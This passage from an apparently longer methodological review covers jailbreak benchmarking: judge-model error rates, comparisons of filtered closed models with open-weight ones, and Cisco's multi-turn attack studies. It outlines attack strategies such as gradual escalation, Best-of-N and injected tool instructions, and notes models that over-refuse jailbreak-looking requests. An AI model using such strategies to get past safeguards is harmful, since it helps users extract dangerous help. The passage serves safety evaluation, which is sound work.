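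Some of these rates are also imprecise. LLaMA Guard's 60% false positive rate on DeepSeek appears to come from 9 of 15 harmless conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. Labelling a random sample gives few harmless conversations when an attack nearly always works, and few harmful ones when it nearly always fails.

Judge errors can also depend on the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that adding meaningless strings to a request can produce confused replies that judges mistake for harmful ones. They also describe an attack for which the choice of judge changed which model appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

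### Agreement, kappa and easy cases

Many papers validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. LLaMA Guard agreed with the human labels on 77.2% of the DeepSeek conversations and 77.9% of the Gemini ones, which suggests that it was equally good on both. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, gives a different picture. *AdversaBench* (2026), a system for automated attacks, defines it as

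$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides gave their labels at random, each at its usual rate. On DeepSeek, people marked 90% of conversations as harmful and LLaMA Guard marked 79%, so $P_e = 0.90\times0.79 + 0.10\times0.21 = 73\%$. The observed 77% is barely better, and kappa is 0.15. On Gemini, chance agreement is only 53%, and kappa is 0.53. *AdversaBench* describes values above 0.8 as strong agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

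A good judge can have a low kappa when nearly all the labels are the same, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. Kappa can also be misleadingly high if most of the sample is easy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals, and the judge labels them all correctly. Of the other 100, 50 are harmful and 50 are harmless, and the judge marks 45 of the harmful ones and 35 of the harmless ones as harmful. Its agreement with the human labels is 96% and its kappa is 0.67, but 35 of the 80 successes it reports are false, and the measured ASR is 8% when the true ASR is 5%.

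The FPR in this example is 3.7% over all harmless replies but 70% over the contested ones. An attack that produces fewer refusals and more borderline replies would therefore raise the overall FPR, even if the judge's error rate on each kind of reply stayed the same. This is one reason error rates measured on one test can be wrong for another.

### The same replies under four judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 replies from the set used to validate the HarmBench classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao took the majority label as correct. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the others were small open-weight language models given a short rubric. Precision is the share of replies marked harmful by the judge that are truly harmful, and recall is another name for the TPR. The last two columns are calculated from the published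 figures, which imply that 270 of the replies were harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall (TPR) | FPR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |
| Human majority | – | – | – | 45% |

The attack success rate (ASR) for the same replies ranges from 3% to 53% depending on the judge. High precision doesn't ensure an accurate score, since Qwen2.5 7B has the highest precision but misses five in six harmful replies. Gao also found that harmless framing around a harmful reply can reverse a judge's verdict.

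Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, close to the 45% from human judgments. For Qwen2.5 7B, it lowers the ASR slightly even though the true rate is more than five times as high, because the method removes false successes but cannot restore missed ones. Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a precision of 90% if half the replies are harmful, but 32% if only 5% are. It is therefore not safe to correct the ASR on one dataset using a precision measured on another.

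The low recall may not apply to better judges. Gao ran the three small language models in a compressed form, did not tune their instructions, and included no leading closed model.

### A test on contested replies

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, examined the effect of changing the attack, the target model or the type of harm. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 100 HarmBench goals. People then rated 6,642 replies from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of the replies themselves and hired annotators for the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the hired annotators' labels and agreed with 95%.

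They then tested four judges on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for every pair of model and attack, so that guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests correctly, and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the cut-off for a harmful verdict would not have helped much. The chance that another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% across attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 50%.

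In Gao's study, the same HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time. Much of the gap probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose their replies. To save effort, they labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which judges get right, and kept the harmless replies most likely to fool a judge. Their sample is therefore closer to the 100 difficult replies in the kappa example than to the full 1,000. Schwinn's conclusion that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip applies to contested replies, not to typical test results.

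Contested replies still matter because many of the reported successes depend on them. According to the published counts, the judge marked 6,642 replies as harmful, but people found only 1,437 of them harmful, a precision of 22%. The problem was especially serious for Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per goal, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before a correction for precision and the lowest after it.

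Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several replies that the judge marks as harmful for each goal, instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, the chance that at least one of five marked replies is truly harmful is $1-0.78^5 = 71\%$. The errors may not be independent, since a judge that wrongly marks one reply to a goal will probably wrongly mark others. Having a person read the marked replies would be more reliable.

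Another remedy is ReliableBench, the 41 of the 100 goals on which judges were most accurate. Judges average 70% accuracy on these goals, up from a baseline that the paper gives as both 57% and 53%. Some of this gain may be luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the goals and to measure the gain. Dropping the other 59 goals also changes what the benchmark measures, and a model could be weakest on the kinds of harm that are hard to judge. The companion dataset, JudgeStressTest, avoids this problem because it tests judges, not target models. It has 971 replies that at most one of the four judges labeled correctly.

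### Studies that find a judge adequate

Some validations are more favourable. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a study of defences against single-turn attacks, Luo and Han (2026) labelled 25 replies marked as jailbreaks and 25 marked as failures from each of ten experiments. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 82% of replies from undefended models (kappa 0.64) and 90% of those from defended models (kappa 0.80). It did at least as well as a GPT-4 judge and clearly better than two other classifiers. Luo and Han's sample is more like an ordinary test than Schwinn and colleagues' because it includes replies that the judges had marked as failures.

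Judges have also done well on narrower subjects. In TAF-MED, GPT-4o's verdicts mostly matched the physicians'. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. The three judges' overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.56 to 0.75, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so a judge with acceptable overall agreement can still apply one criterion badly.

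How accurate a judge must be depends on the comparison. An accuracy of 82% is enough to show that a defence has cut the ASR from 80% to 10%, but not to rank two models that are 5 points apart, unless the testers know that the judge makes the same errors on both.

### Adding more judges

A panel of judges can cancel out individual mistakes if the mistakes are independent. If three such judges each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a majority vote has a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3%. A unanimity rule, like the one in MT-JailBench, has an FPR of only 0.1%, but its TPR falls to 73%. If all three judges make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge under either rule.

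Language models do share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On one dataset it was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

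These questions are unrelated to safety, but the evidence from jailbreak replies is similar. Schwinn and colleagues found that, for some goals, their judges nearly always agreed with one another but were usually wrong. Judges that were 51% to 59% accurate overall were right about only 17% to 30% of the replies that had fooled all the other judges. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that the best panel of three was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge.

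A panel is still useful for finding replies that a person should read, since disagreement means that at least one judge is wrong. Preferably, the judges should not be the models under test. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used the same three models as targets and judges, so one judge always scored its own model's replies. The logs record when this happened, so readers can at least check for favouritism.

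### Drawing the human-labelled sample

Labelling only the replies that a judge has marked as harmful measures its precision, but not how many harmful replies it missed. Estimating the TPR also requires labelling a sample of unmarked replies, which is harder when harm is rare. Suppose the judge marks 100 of 1,000 replies, and people find that 70 of them are harmful. They then read 100 of the 900 unmarked replies and find 2 harmful ones, which suggests that the judge missed 18. The estimated TPR is $70/88 \approx 80\%$, but with only two missed cases in the sample, it could be from about 53% to 97%.

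A benchmark with ten models and five attacks would need 10,000 labels if each combination of model and attack had its own sample of 200. It may be more practical to label only the combinations that decide the ranking and treat small differences between the others as ties.

Fiedler prefers a method called PPI++ when the judge is weak. It starts from the rate that people found in the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

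$$\hat a = \bar Y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the human rate in the sample, $p_{\text{test}}$ and $p_{\text{sample}}$ are the judge's rates in the full test and in the sample, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge's rates get. If people find 22% of the sample harmful, the judge marks 28% of the sample and 26% of the full test as harmful, and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the estimate is $22 + 0.8\times(26-28) = 20.4\%$. A poor judge gets a $\lambda$ close to zero, which leaves the human rate almost unchanged, whereas the other correction divides by a number close to zero. With this method, the labelled replies must come from the model being scored, so labels from one model cannot be reused for another.

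### Disagreement between people, and longer conversations

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but people disagree about safety too. In part of the *DICES Dataset* (2023), which contains chatbot conversations of up to five turns, safety experts and a majority of ordinary raters gave different labels in 34% of cases. A judge that matched the experts perfectly would be wrong in a third of cases by the majority's standard. Raters can also make mistakes. When Gao had two people label 80 harmful replies surrounded by harmless framing, they disagreed on five, and in two of those an opening refusal had misled one of them.

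Adding raters helps with random mistakes but does not settle what should count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until the testers have defined success. Benchmark designers should therefore publish their instructions to raters and how often the raters disagreed. They can also calculate the ASR separately from each rater group's labels to see whether the models' ranking depends on whose standard applies.

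Longer conversations can make judging harder. *ObjexMT* (2025) tested whether six models could work out an attacker's hidden goal from a transcript. Accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower when the goal was spread over five or six turns than in conversations of one or two turns, yet the models remained overconfident. Accuracy recovered at seven or more turns because attackers often repeated the goal later. A benchmark can avoid part of this problem by telling the judge the goal, but the judge must still connect information from different turns, and its error rates may rise or fall with length.

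Gao, Luo and Han, and Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies to single-turn attacks, so the judge error rates they measured can't be used to correct a multi-turn score. Testers need labelled conversations from their own benchmark, with enough short and long ones to measure the error rate for each group separately.

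## Making open-weight and closed models comparable

Even with a perfect judge, a comparison can be unfair because the two scores may come from different kinds of system. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware tests the model alone, while someone who uses a closed model through its programming interface (API) also tests any filters the owner has put around it. The tester usually can't switch those filters off.

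### Model, interface or product

There are three things a benchmark could compare, and each answers a different question.

| Object of the test | What protects it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Its own training | How well does the model itself resist? |
| Programming interface | Training and the provider's filters | What could someone with an API key get from the service? |
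| Finished product | All of these, plus the product's own system prompt, account checks and monitoring | What could an ordinary user get from the app? |

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without separate safeguards, but normally only the owner can test a closed model this way. Zhang and colleagues call their scores "system-level measurements" because safeguards such as GPT-5's safety classifiers may have contributed to them.

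The argument for equal access is that if two models run under the same conditions without filters, a difference in attack success rate (ASR) comes from the models themselves. This matters to a company choosing a model for its own product, because the company may later move to a host with different filters or none. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection an application gets from its model or cloud provider "borrowed safety", because the application does not control it and may lose it.

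The argument for testing systems as deployed is that real attackers have to get past the filters too. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested closed models from four companies through their APIs for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*. They point out that companies hosting their own models usually add defences beyond the model's training. A test that left these out would not count the protection they add.

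Suppose a closed model gives harmful help in 40% of conversations, and its owner's filter stops three quarters of those replies. The ASR of the whole system is

$$0.40 \times (1-0.75) = 10\%.$$

An open-weight model without a filter has an ASR of 25%. It is more robust than the closed model alone, but less robust than the closed model with its filter. A leaderboard that shows only 10% and 25% should therefore make clear whether it ranks models or whole systems. It also shouldn't imply that an open-weight model has to run unfiltered. With a filter that stopped the same share of its harmful replies, the open-weight system would have an ASR of about 6%.

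### How much a filter helps

The most informative design tests each model with and without the same filter. Two studies did this with NBF, a defence that follows the whole conversation and tries to stop it from becoming unsafe. Song and colleagues used the scripted conversations of MultiBreak, while Zhang and colleagues used an adaptive attack that combined the best parts of two earlier attacks.

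| Target model | Type of attack | ASR without NBF | ASR with NBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Scripted | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scripted | 62.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o | Adaptive | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Adaptive | 88.7% | 84.1% |

NBF prevented 61% to 73% of the scripted attack's successes but only about 4% to 5% of the adaptive attack's. A plausible explanation is that only an adaptive attacker can react to a block. The studies also used different target models, so the type of attack may not explain the whole difference.

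The effect of retries is easy to see in the earlier example. Suppose the closed model always gives harmful help on the same 40% of goals, and the filter stops each harmful reply with a probability of 75%, independently of the others. An attacker with four tries gets at least one reply through on

$$0.40 \times (1-0.75^4) = 27\%$$

of the goals. If the open-weight model also fails on a fixed set of goals, its ASR stays at 25%, and the closed system is now slightly less robust. A filter's benefit therefore has to come with a budget, just like an attack's success rate.

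Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They tested attacks against the full pipeline, with filters on both the user's message and the model's reply, and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. They suggest that tests of models alone may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. However, a real service does not run all the filters in a study, and an attack that one filter detects may get past another.

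Filters also stop some harmless conversations, and Xin and colleagues see room for a better balance between catching attacks and allowing ordinary use. A filter that blocked everything would have an ASR of zero, so a benchmark that gives credit for filters should also report how many harmless conversations they stop. The same caution applies to models that refuse too readily. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests asked plainly, possibly because they had learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

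### Counting blocked conversations

Filters also complicate scoring when a conversation ends without a reply to judge. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, 20 succeed, 50 fail and 30 end in a block or an error message. The attack success rate is 20% if the tester counts those 30 as failures, and $20/70 \approx 28.6\%$ if the tester leaves them out.

How to count a missing reply depends on what is being tested and why the reply is missing. In a test of the whole system, a safety block is a failed attack and belongs in the denominator. A network fault isn't evidence about safety, so the tester should rerun that conversation or leave it out. If 24 of the 30 missing replies were safety blocks and six were network faults, leaving out the faults would give the system an ASR of $20/94 = 21.3\%$.

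In a test of the model alone, a block leaves the outcome unknown. The model might have refused in all 30 blocked conversations or given harmful help in all of them, so its ASR could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. The 28.6% figure is right only if the blocked conversations would have succeeded as often as the others. That is doubtful, since a good filter blocks most often where harm is most likely.

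Hossain and colleagues hid instructions in tool results and stored notes to see whether AI agents would follow them and print a harmless marker. None of 90 such attacks succeeded against GPT-5 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure's filter stopped 54 of them, and GPT-5 resisted the other 36 itself, so its ASR without the filter could have been anything from 0% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B also had an ASR of 0%, but they had no provider filter and resisted all 90 attacks themselves. These were prompt-injection tests, not jailbreaks, but recording which layer stopped each attack would be just as useful in a jailbreak benchmark.

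If an API blocks many runs, a comparison can become impossible. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for two closed GPT models, but API safety restrictions cut short many runs on other closed models, which prevented a comprehensive comparison.

Multi-turn tests also need a rule for what happens after a filter blocks a message. If the attacker can reword a message after the model refuses it, but a block ends the conversation, the attacker gets fewer tries against the filtered system. Its ASR would then be lower partly because of the rule. Treating refusals and blocks alike avoids this, unless the real service also ends the conversation after a block.

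### Conditions to match or disclose

Testers can control some differences between models, including the system prompt, which can have a large effect. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack messages fixed and changed only the system prompt, which gave the target model one of five personalities. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 2% of the time in the default setting and 58% of the time when the prompt described a conscientious personality. The success rate of another attack, on Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 54% to as low as 2%.

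At least one of the five personalities raised the ASR in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. With five chances for each combination, we would expect some small increases by chance, but not one of 56 points. Role descriptions also affected the ASR. When Park and colleagues tried 15 of the kind that users share with one another, the ASR in one test went from 14% to between 4% and 64%, depending on the description. All seven models were older open-weight ones, so newer models may be more stable. Still, if a comparison gives one model a system prompt and another none, the difference in ASR could come from the prompt.

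Testers can use the same system prompt for every model they reach through an API. They can't do this with a finished product, whose owner may keep the prompt secret. The test then measures the prompt along with the model, and testers should state this in their report.

The available evidence suggests that sampling settings matter less. Song and colleagues say that changing the temperature from 1 to 0 moved MultiBreak's ASR by only 1 to 6 percentage points. But their published figures for Llama 3.1 8B differ by 9.4 points, with 68.2% at a temperature of 1 (as judged by LLaMA Guard) and 58.8% at 0. The second figure comes from a subsample, which may explain part of the gap.

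Timm and colleagues give a good example of how to disclose mismatched settings. They allowed 128,000 tokens of output for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A short limit could cut off a harmful reply before it became useful, but they found possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the lowest limit.

The reasoning setting also differed. Gemini and Grok ran at their highest level from the start, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the first round at a medium level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and turning it on halved Grok 4.1 Fast's ASR in Cisco's test. The difference therefore put Claude and GPT at a disadvantage, but they still came out best. Neither had any "universal" jailbreaks, which in this test meant attacks that succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in one field of harm. Among 1,000 randomly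 assembled attacks, Timm and colleagues found 63 universal ones against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four models are closed, so being closed does not by itself guarantee strong protection.

"High" reasoning can mean a different amount of computing in each company's models, so matching settings by name may not be enough to make models comparable. Testers should also report how many reasoning tokens each model used, where the API provides this.

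Test results for an open-weight model may also depend on who hosts it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that hosts of the same model can differ in their safety wrappers, in how much text the model can take in, and in quantization, a form of compression that stores the model's parameters less precisely. A hosted model may therefore have a filter that the tester doesn't know about. To test the model alone, it is safer to run the published weights directly and report any compression.

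The attack budget should be the same for all models, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend for comparisons of attacks. To apply this to closed models, benchmark designers have to decide whether a blocked message counts as an attempt. If it doesn't, an attacker can send more messages to a filtered system than to an unfiltered one.

### Attacks tuned on another model

A transfer attack is developed on one model and then tried on another. Open-weight models are convenient for developing these attacks because some methods need access to the model's parameters, and because nobody can close the tester's account for sending too many harmful requests. The tester then tries the attack on a closed model, which it was not designed for.

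Let $A(k, m)$ be the ASR of attack $k$ on model $m$. Suppose a tester has a fixed set of possible attacks and picks the one that works best on each model, so that $k_{\text{open}}$ is the best attack on the open-weight model and $k_{\text{closed}}$ the best on the closed one. By definition,

$$A(k_{\text{open}}, \text{closed}) \le A(k_{\text{closed}}, \text{closed}).$$

The transfer score is therefore at most as high as the score from an attack chosen for the closed model. For example, the best attack on an open-weight model might succeed 60% of the time on that model but 25% on a closed model, while another attack would succeed 60% on the closed model. The two models are equally vulnerable to an attacker who can choose the best attack for each, but the transfer test shows a gap of 35 points. MTJ-Bench has this weakness because it tested its one closed model only with transfer attacks.

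Transferring attacks to another model doesn't always lower the ASR much. Song and colleagues tested the closed GPT-5 with conversations developed on the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The ASR on GPT-5 was slightly lower than on GPT-OSS-20B when LLaMA Guard was the judge, and slightly higher (54.9% compared with 53.5%) when GPT-4o-mini was. The two target models come from the same company and may share weaknesses, so this doesn't show that attacks transfer equally well to other companies' models.

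Tuning can also distort comparisons among open-weight models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* chose its attack settings by their success against three open-weight models. Its rule is to exclude a model from the ranking if it helped create or tune the attacks, but it ranked Qwen2.5 7B, which had helped write the prompts for one of the 11 attacks and was one of the three models used to choose the settings.

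MLCommons kept the model in and calculated how much the first overlap could matter. If $R$ is Qwen's rate of unsafe replies over all 11 attacks, and the affected attack succeeded every time, the average over the other ten is

$$\frac{11R-1}{10} = R-\frac{1-R}{10}.$$

With $R = 30\%$, removing the attack would lower the rate by at most 7 points, to 23%. According to MLCommons, this would not have changed the model's grade. The calculation leaves out any advantage the other ten attacks gained from having their settings tuned partly on Qwen.

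### One black-box protocol for every model

One way to avoid unequal access is to treat all models as black boxes, so the attacker can only send messages and read replies. If the attacker is adaptive, every model then faces at least some attacks developed against it, not just attacks transferred from other models. The test also includes any filters the provider uses.

Zhang and colleagues ran their combined attack on 21 models in this way. The average ASR was 81% for the 12 open-weight models and 57% for the nine closed ones. Part of that gap may come from reasoning, which was on for seven of the closed models but only three of the open-weight ones. Among the models with reasoning on, the average was 76% for open-weight models and 59% for closed ones, a gap of 17 points instead of 24. With only three open-weight models in that comparison, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap is due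 to openness.

ASR also varied widely within each group, which the averages don't show. Among the closed models, it ranged from 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86% for Gemini 3 Flash. The open-weight Nemotron 3 Super, at 56%, had a lower ASR than five of the nine closed models.

*aiXamine* (2026), another black-box leaderboard, reports very different results. It scores robustness to three attacks, with higher scores for safer models. Four open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored 98.7 to 99.5, above every model it tested through an owner's API, including Claude 4.5 at 98.5 and GPT-5 at 90.2. In Zhang and colleagues' test, two closed Qwen 3.5 models had ASRs of 52% and 65%. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different attacks and different models from the same family. They show that rankings can depend on the attack even when all models are tested under a common protocol.

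A black-box protocol also can't separate the model's own resistance from the filter's, and it doesn't account for filters that a company might add to an open-weight model. It leaves out some defences too. Song and colleagues could not test one of their two defences on closed models because it needs an extra trained component inside the model. Since people who download a model's weights can alter them, a chat test covers less of the risk from open-weight models than from closed ones.

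### Models that change or disappear

A score for a closed model describes the service on the days of the test. Timm and colleagues give the week in which they tested each model, so readers can match a result to a release. This matters because an update can make a model safer in one area and no safer, or less safe, in another. In their tests, expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological harm against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, there were about as many universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more.

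Conclusions about a company's models can go out of date quickly. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, first tested only Anthropic's models, which seemed to defend themselves well. Adding older GPT and Gemini models reversed that impression, and adding the newer GPT-5.6 models then reversed the result for GPT. The study describes this safety as a "moving property" of the provider and the release, among other things.

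Those new versions had new names, but an owner can also change a model or its filters without changing the name. A tester who runs one model in June and another in July may not notice. A dated model name helps identify the model, but the filters around it may still change.

Testers can check for silent changes by running the same set of scripted conversations at the start and end of the test. The set needs to be fairly large, because with 200 conversations each time and an ASR of about 40%, a change of less than about 10 points could be due to chance. Testing all the models in parallel, a few conversations at a time, also helps keep a change partway through from affecting only the last model in the queue.

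A model can become unavailable before testing is finished. The provider withdrew Grok 3 and Grok 4 during the work on *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, so the paper could report only the results already collected. This can also happen to open-weight models on a hosted service. MLCommons planned to test ten but lost two when its host changed which models it offered. Others can still run those models from their published weights, but nobody outside the company can rerun a closed model after it is withdrawn.

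### Permission to test

Jailbreak tests send many harmful requests, as abusive users do. Yang and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of MTJ-Bench because they lacked consent from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and feared that OpenAI might block their account. MLCommons left out all closed models, partly because the owners' terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing.

Its other reason was data retention. A tester who sends prompts to a closed model's API gives the owner a copy, which the owner could use to train the next version. MLCommons can control what happens to its prompts more easily with open-weight models. Comparing both kinds of model therefore makes it harder to keep a test set secret. A partial solution is to use a fresh sample of conversations for each round and never reuse those an owner has seen.

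Restrictions can also affect the results of models that do get tested. If the owner closes the account halfway through, the remaining conversations are missing, and they may be the most harmful ones if the tester left those until last. Running the goals in random order prevents this bias. An owner could also apply stricter filters to an account after the first warnings, in which case the later conversations would test a different system from the earlier ones. Those stricter filters are part of a finished product's protection and should count when testing the product, but they change the test conditions in a comparison of models.

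Approved research access keeps researchers from being banned, but it can change what they are testing. If an owner exempts them from its filters or monitoring, their results are closer to those for the model alone and don't describe what the public gets. The most useful arrangement would allow one run through the public service and another with the filters off. The owner could also report which layer stopped each attack. Researchers should state the type of account they used and any exemptions they received.

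If a model's owner learns the details of the attacks before testing ends, it can defend against those attacks and get a better score without making the model safer against others. Testers can prevent this by finishing all the runs and saving the replies before they share the attacks. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice and would have withheld the name of any model whose licence required it, but none did. Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their defences.

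## Cisco's tests of open-weight and closed models

A security team at Cisco has published two multi-turn studies, one of eight open-weight models and one of 15 closed models. Comparing their results shows which kind of model is safer only if the two studies measured the same thing.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells AI Defense, a security product for companies that use AI, and ran the first study with one of that product's tools. Cisco says the second study's methods and findings also inform the product. Cisco gains if customers believe every model needs extra protection, which could affect how hard the tests are and how the reports describe the results. It has less reason to favour one model over another, though Anthropic's models may be an exception. In November 2026, six months after the second study, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense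 to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that an Anthropic model would become part of AI Defense. Chang is an author of both studies, and Anthropic's models did well in the second.

### Eight open-weight models

The first study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), sent each model 1,024 single prompts from Cisco's private collection. Its multi-turn test pursued each of 96 goals with five strategies: gradual escalation, splitting a request into pieces, role-play, ambiguous context, and reframing a request after a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacker's messages, adapting them to the replies, and judged the results. The last column of the table shows the multi-turn ASR divided by the single-turn ASR.

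| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

Chang and colleagues describe the increase as 2 to 10 times, but by their own figures it is 1.7 to 8.5 times. The two tests rank most of the models similarly. The clear exception is Google's Gemma 3 1B, which ranks fifth for robustness against single prompts but first in conversation.

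The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is a weak point because it is several years old and scored conversations it had helped to write. Chang and colleagues argue that using one model for both jobs made the assessment objective, but they report no comparison with human labels, and they warn in a disclaimer of false positives and negatives.

The paper also doesn't make clear what its percentages measure. It reports judging success for each conversation, with 499 conversations across all eight models, or about 62 per model. But Mistral's ASR under the ambiguous-context strategy is 94.78%, and no share of fewer than 115 yes-or-no verdicts rounds to that figure. Mistral's rates for the five strategies together require at least 602 verdicts, more than the 499 conversations reported for all the models. Either the paper gives the wrong number of conversations, or each conversation received several verdicts.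 Without the real number, readers can't calculate a margin of error for the multi-turn results.

### Fifteen closed models

For the second study, *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models, or 30,090 in all, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The 15 include Grok 4.1 Fast twice, with reasoning on and off. The next table shows nine of the 15, from the lowest single-turn ASR to the highest.

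| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
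| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

The other six are four more Claude models and the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4, with multi-turn ASRs from 12.18% to 16.20%. The median multi-turn ASR is 16.20%, and all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn one. The report's subtitle says that frontier closed models "collapse" under iterative pressure, which describes Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning fairly well, but not the group as a whole.

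### Why the ranking changes

Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite rank in opposite order on the two tests. Gemini's single-turn ASR is 46 points lower than Nova Lite's, but its multi-turn ASR is 44 points higher. Cisco concludes that a single-turn score is a poor guide to how well a model will resist attacks over a conversation.

The conclusion is sound as advice, but the figures don't isolate the effect of having more turns. An attacker with several turns can always begin with the message that would have worked alone. In the Nova results, the multi-turn ASR is 35 points lower than the single-turn ASR, which could hardly happen if both tests covered the same requests and techniques. The single prompts include impersonation and paraphrasing techniques, and they succeed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and attempts to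 extract a model's hidden instructions. The Nova models may be weak against single-message techniques that the multi-turn attacker never used.

Cisco also chose its prompts partly for their high success rates and cautions that the results do not estimate how often such failures happen in real use. To measure the effect of turns alone, Cisco would have to send the same requests in both formats, as Gibbs and colleagues did.

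The comparison between the two Grok settings is much cleaner because the model and test stayed the same. Turning reasoning on lowered the multi-turn ASR by 45 points and the single-turn ASR by 10. Cisco argues that companies should publish how such settings affect safety, especially since, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, reasoning is off by default. But the result comes from one model, so it is weak evidence of how much reasoning would help others.

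A combined score can hide these differences. Cisco ranks models on its public leaderboard by a security score that gives equal weight to resisting single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Applied to the second study, this formula gives Gemini 3 Pro

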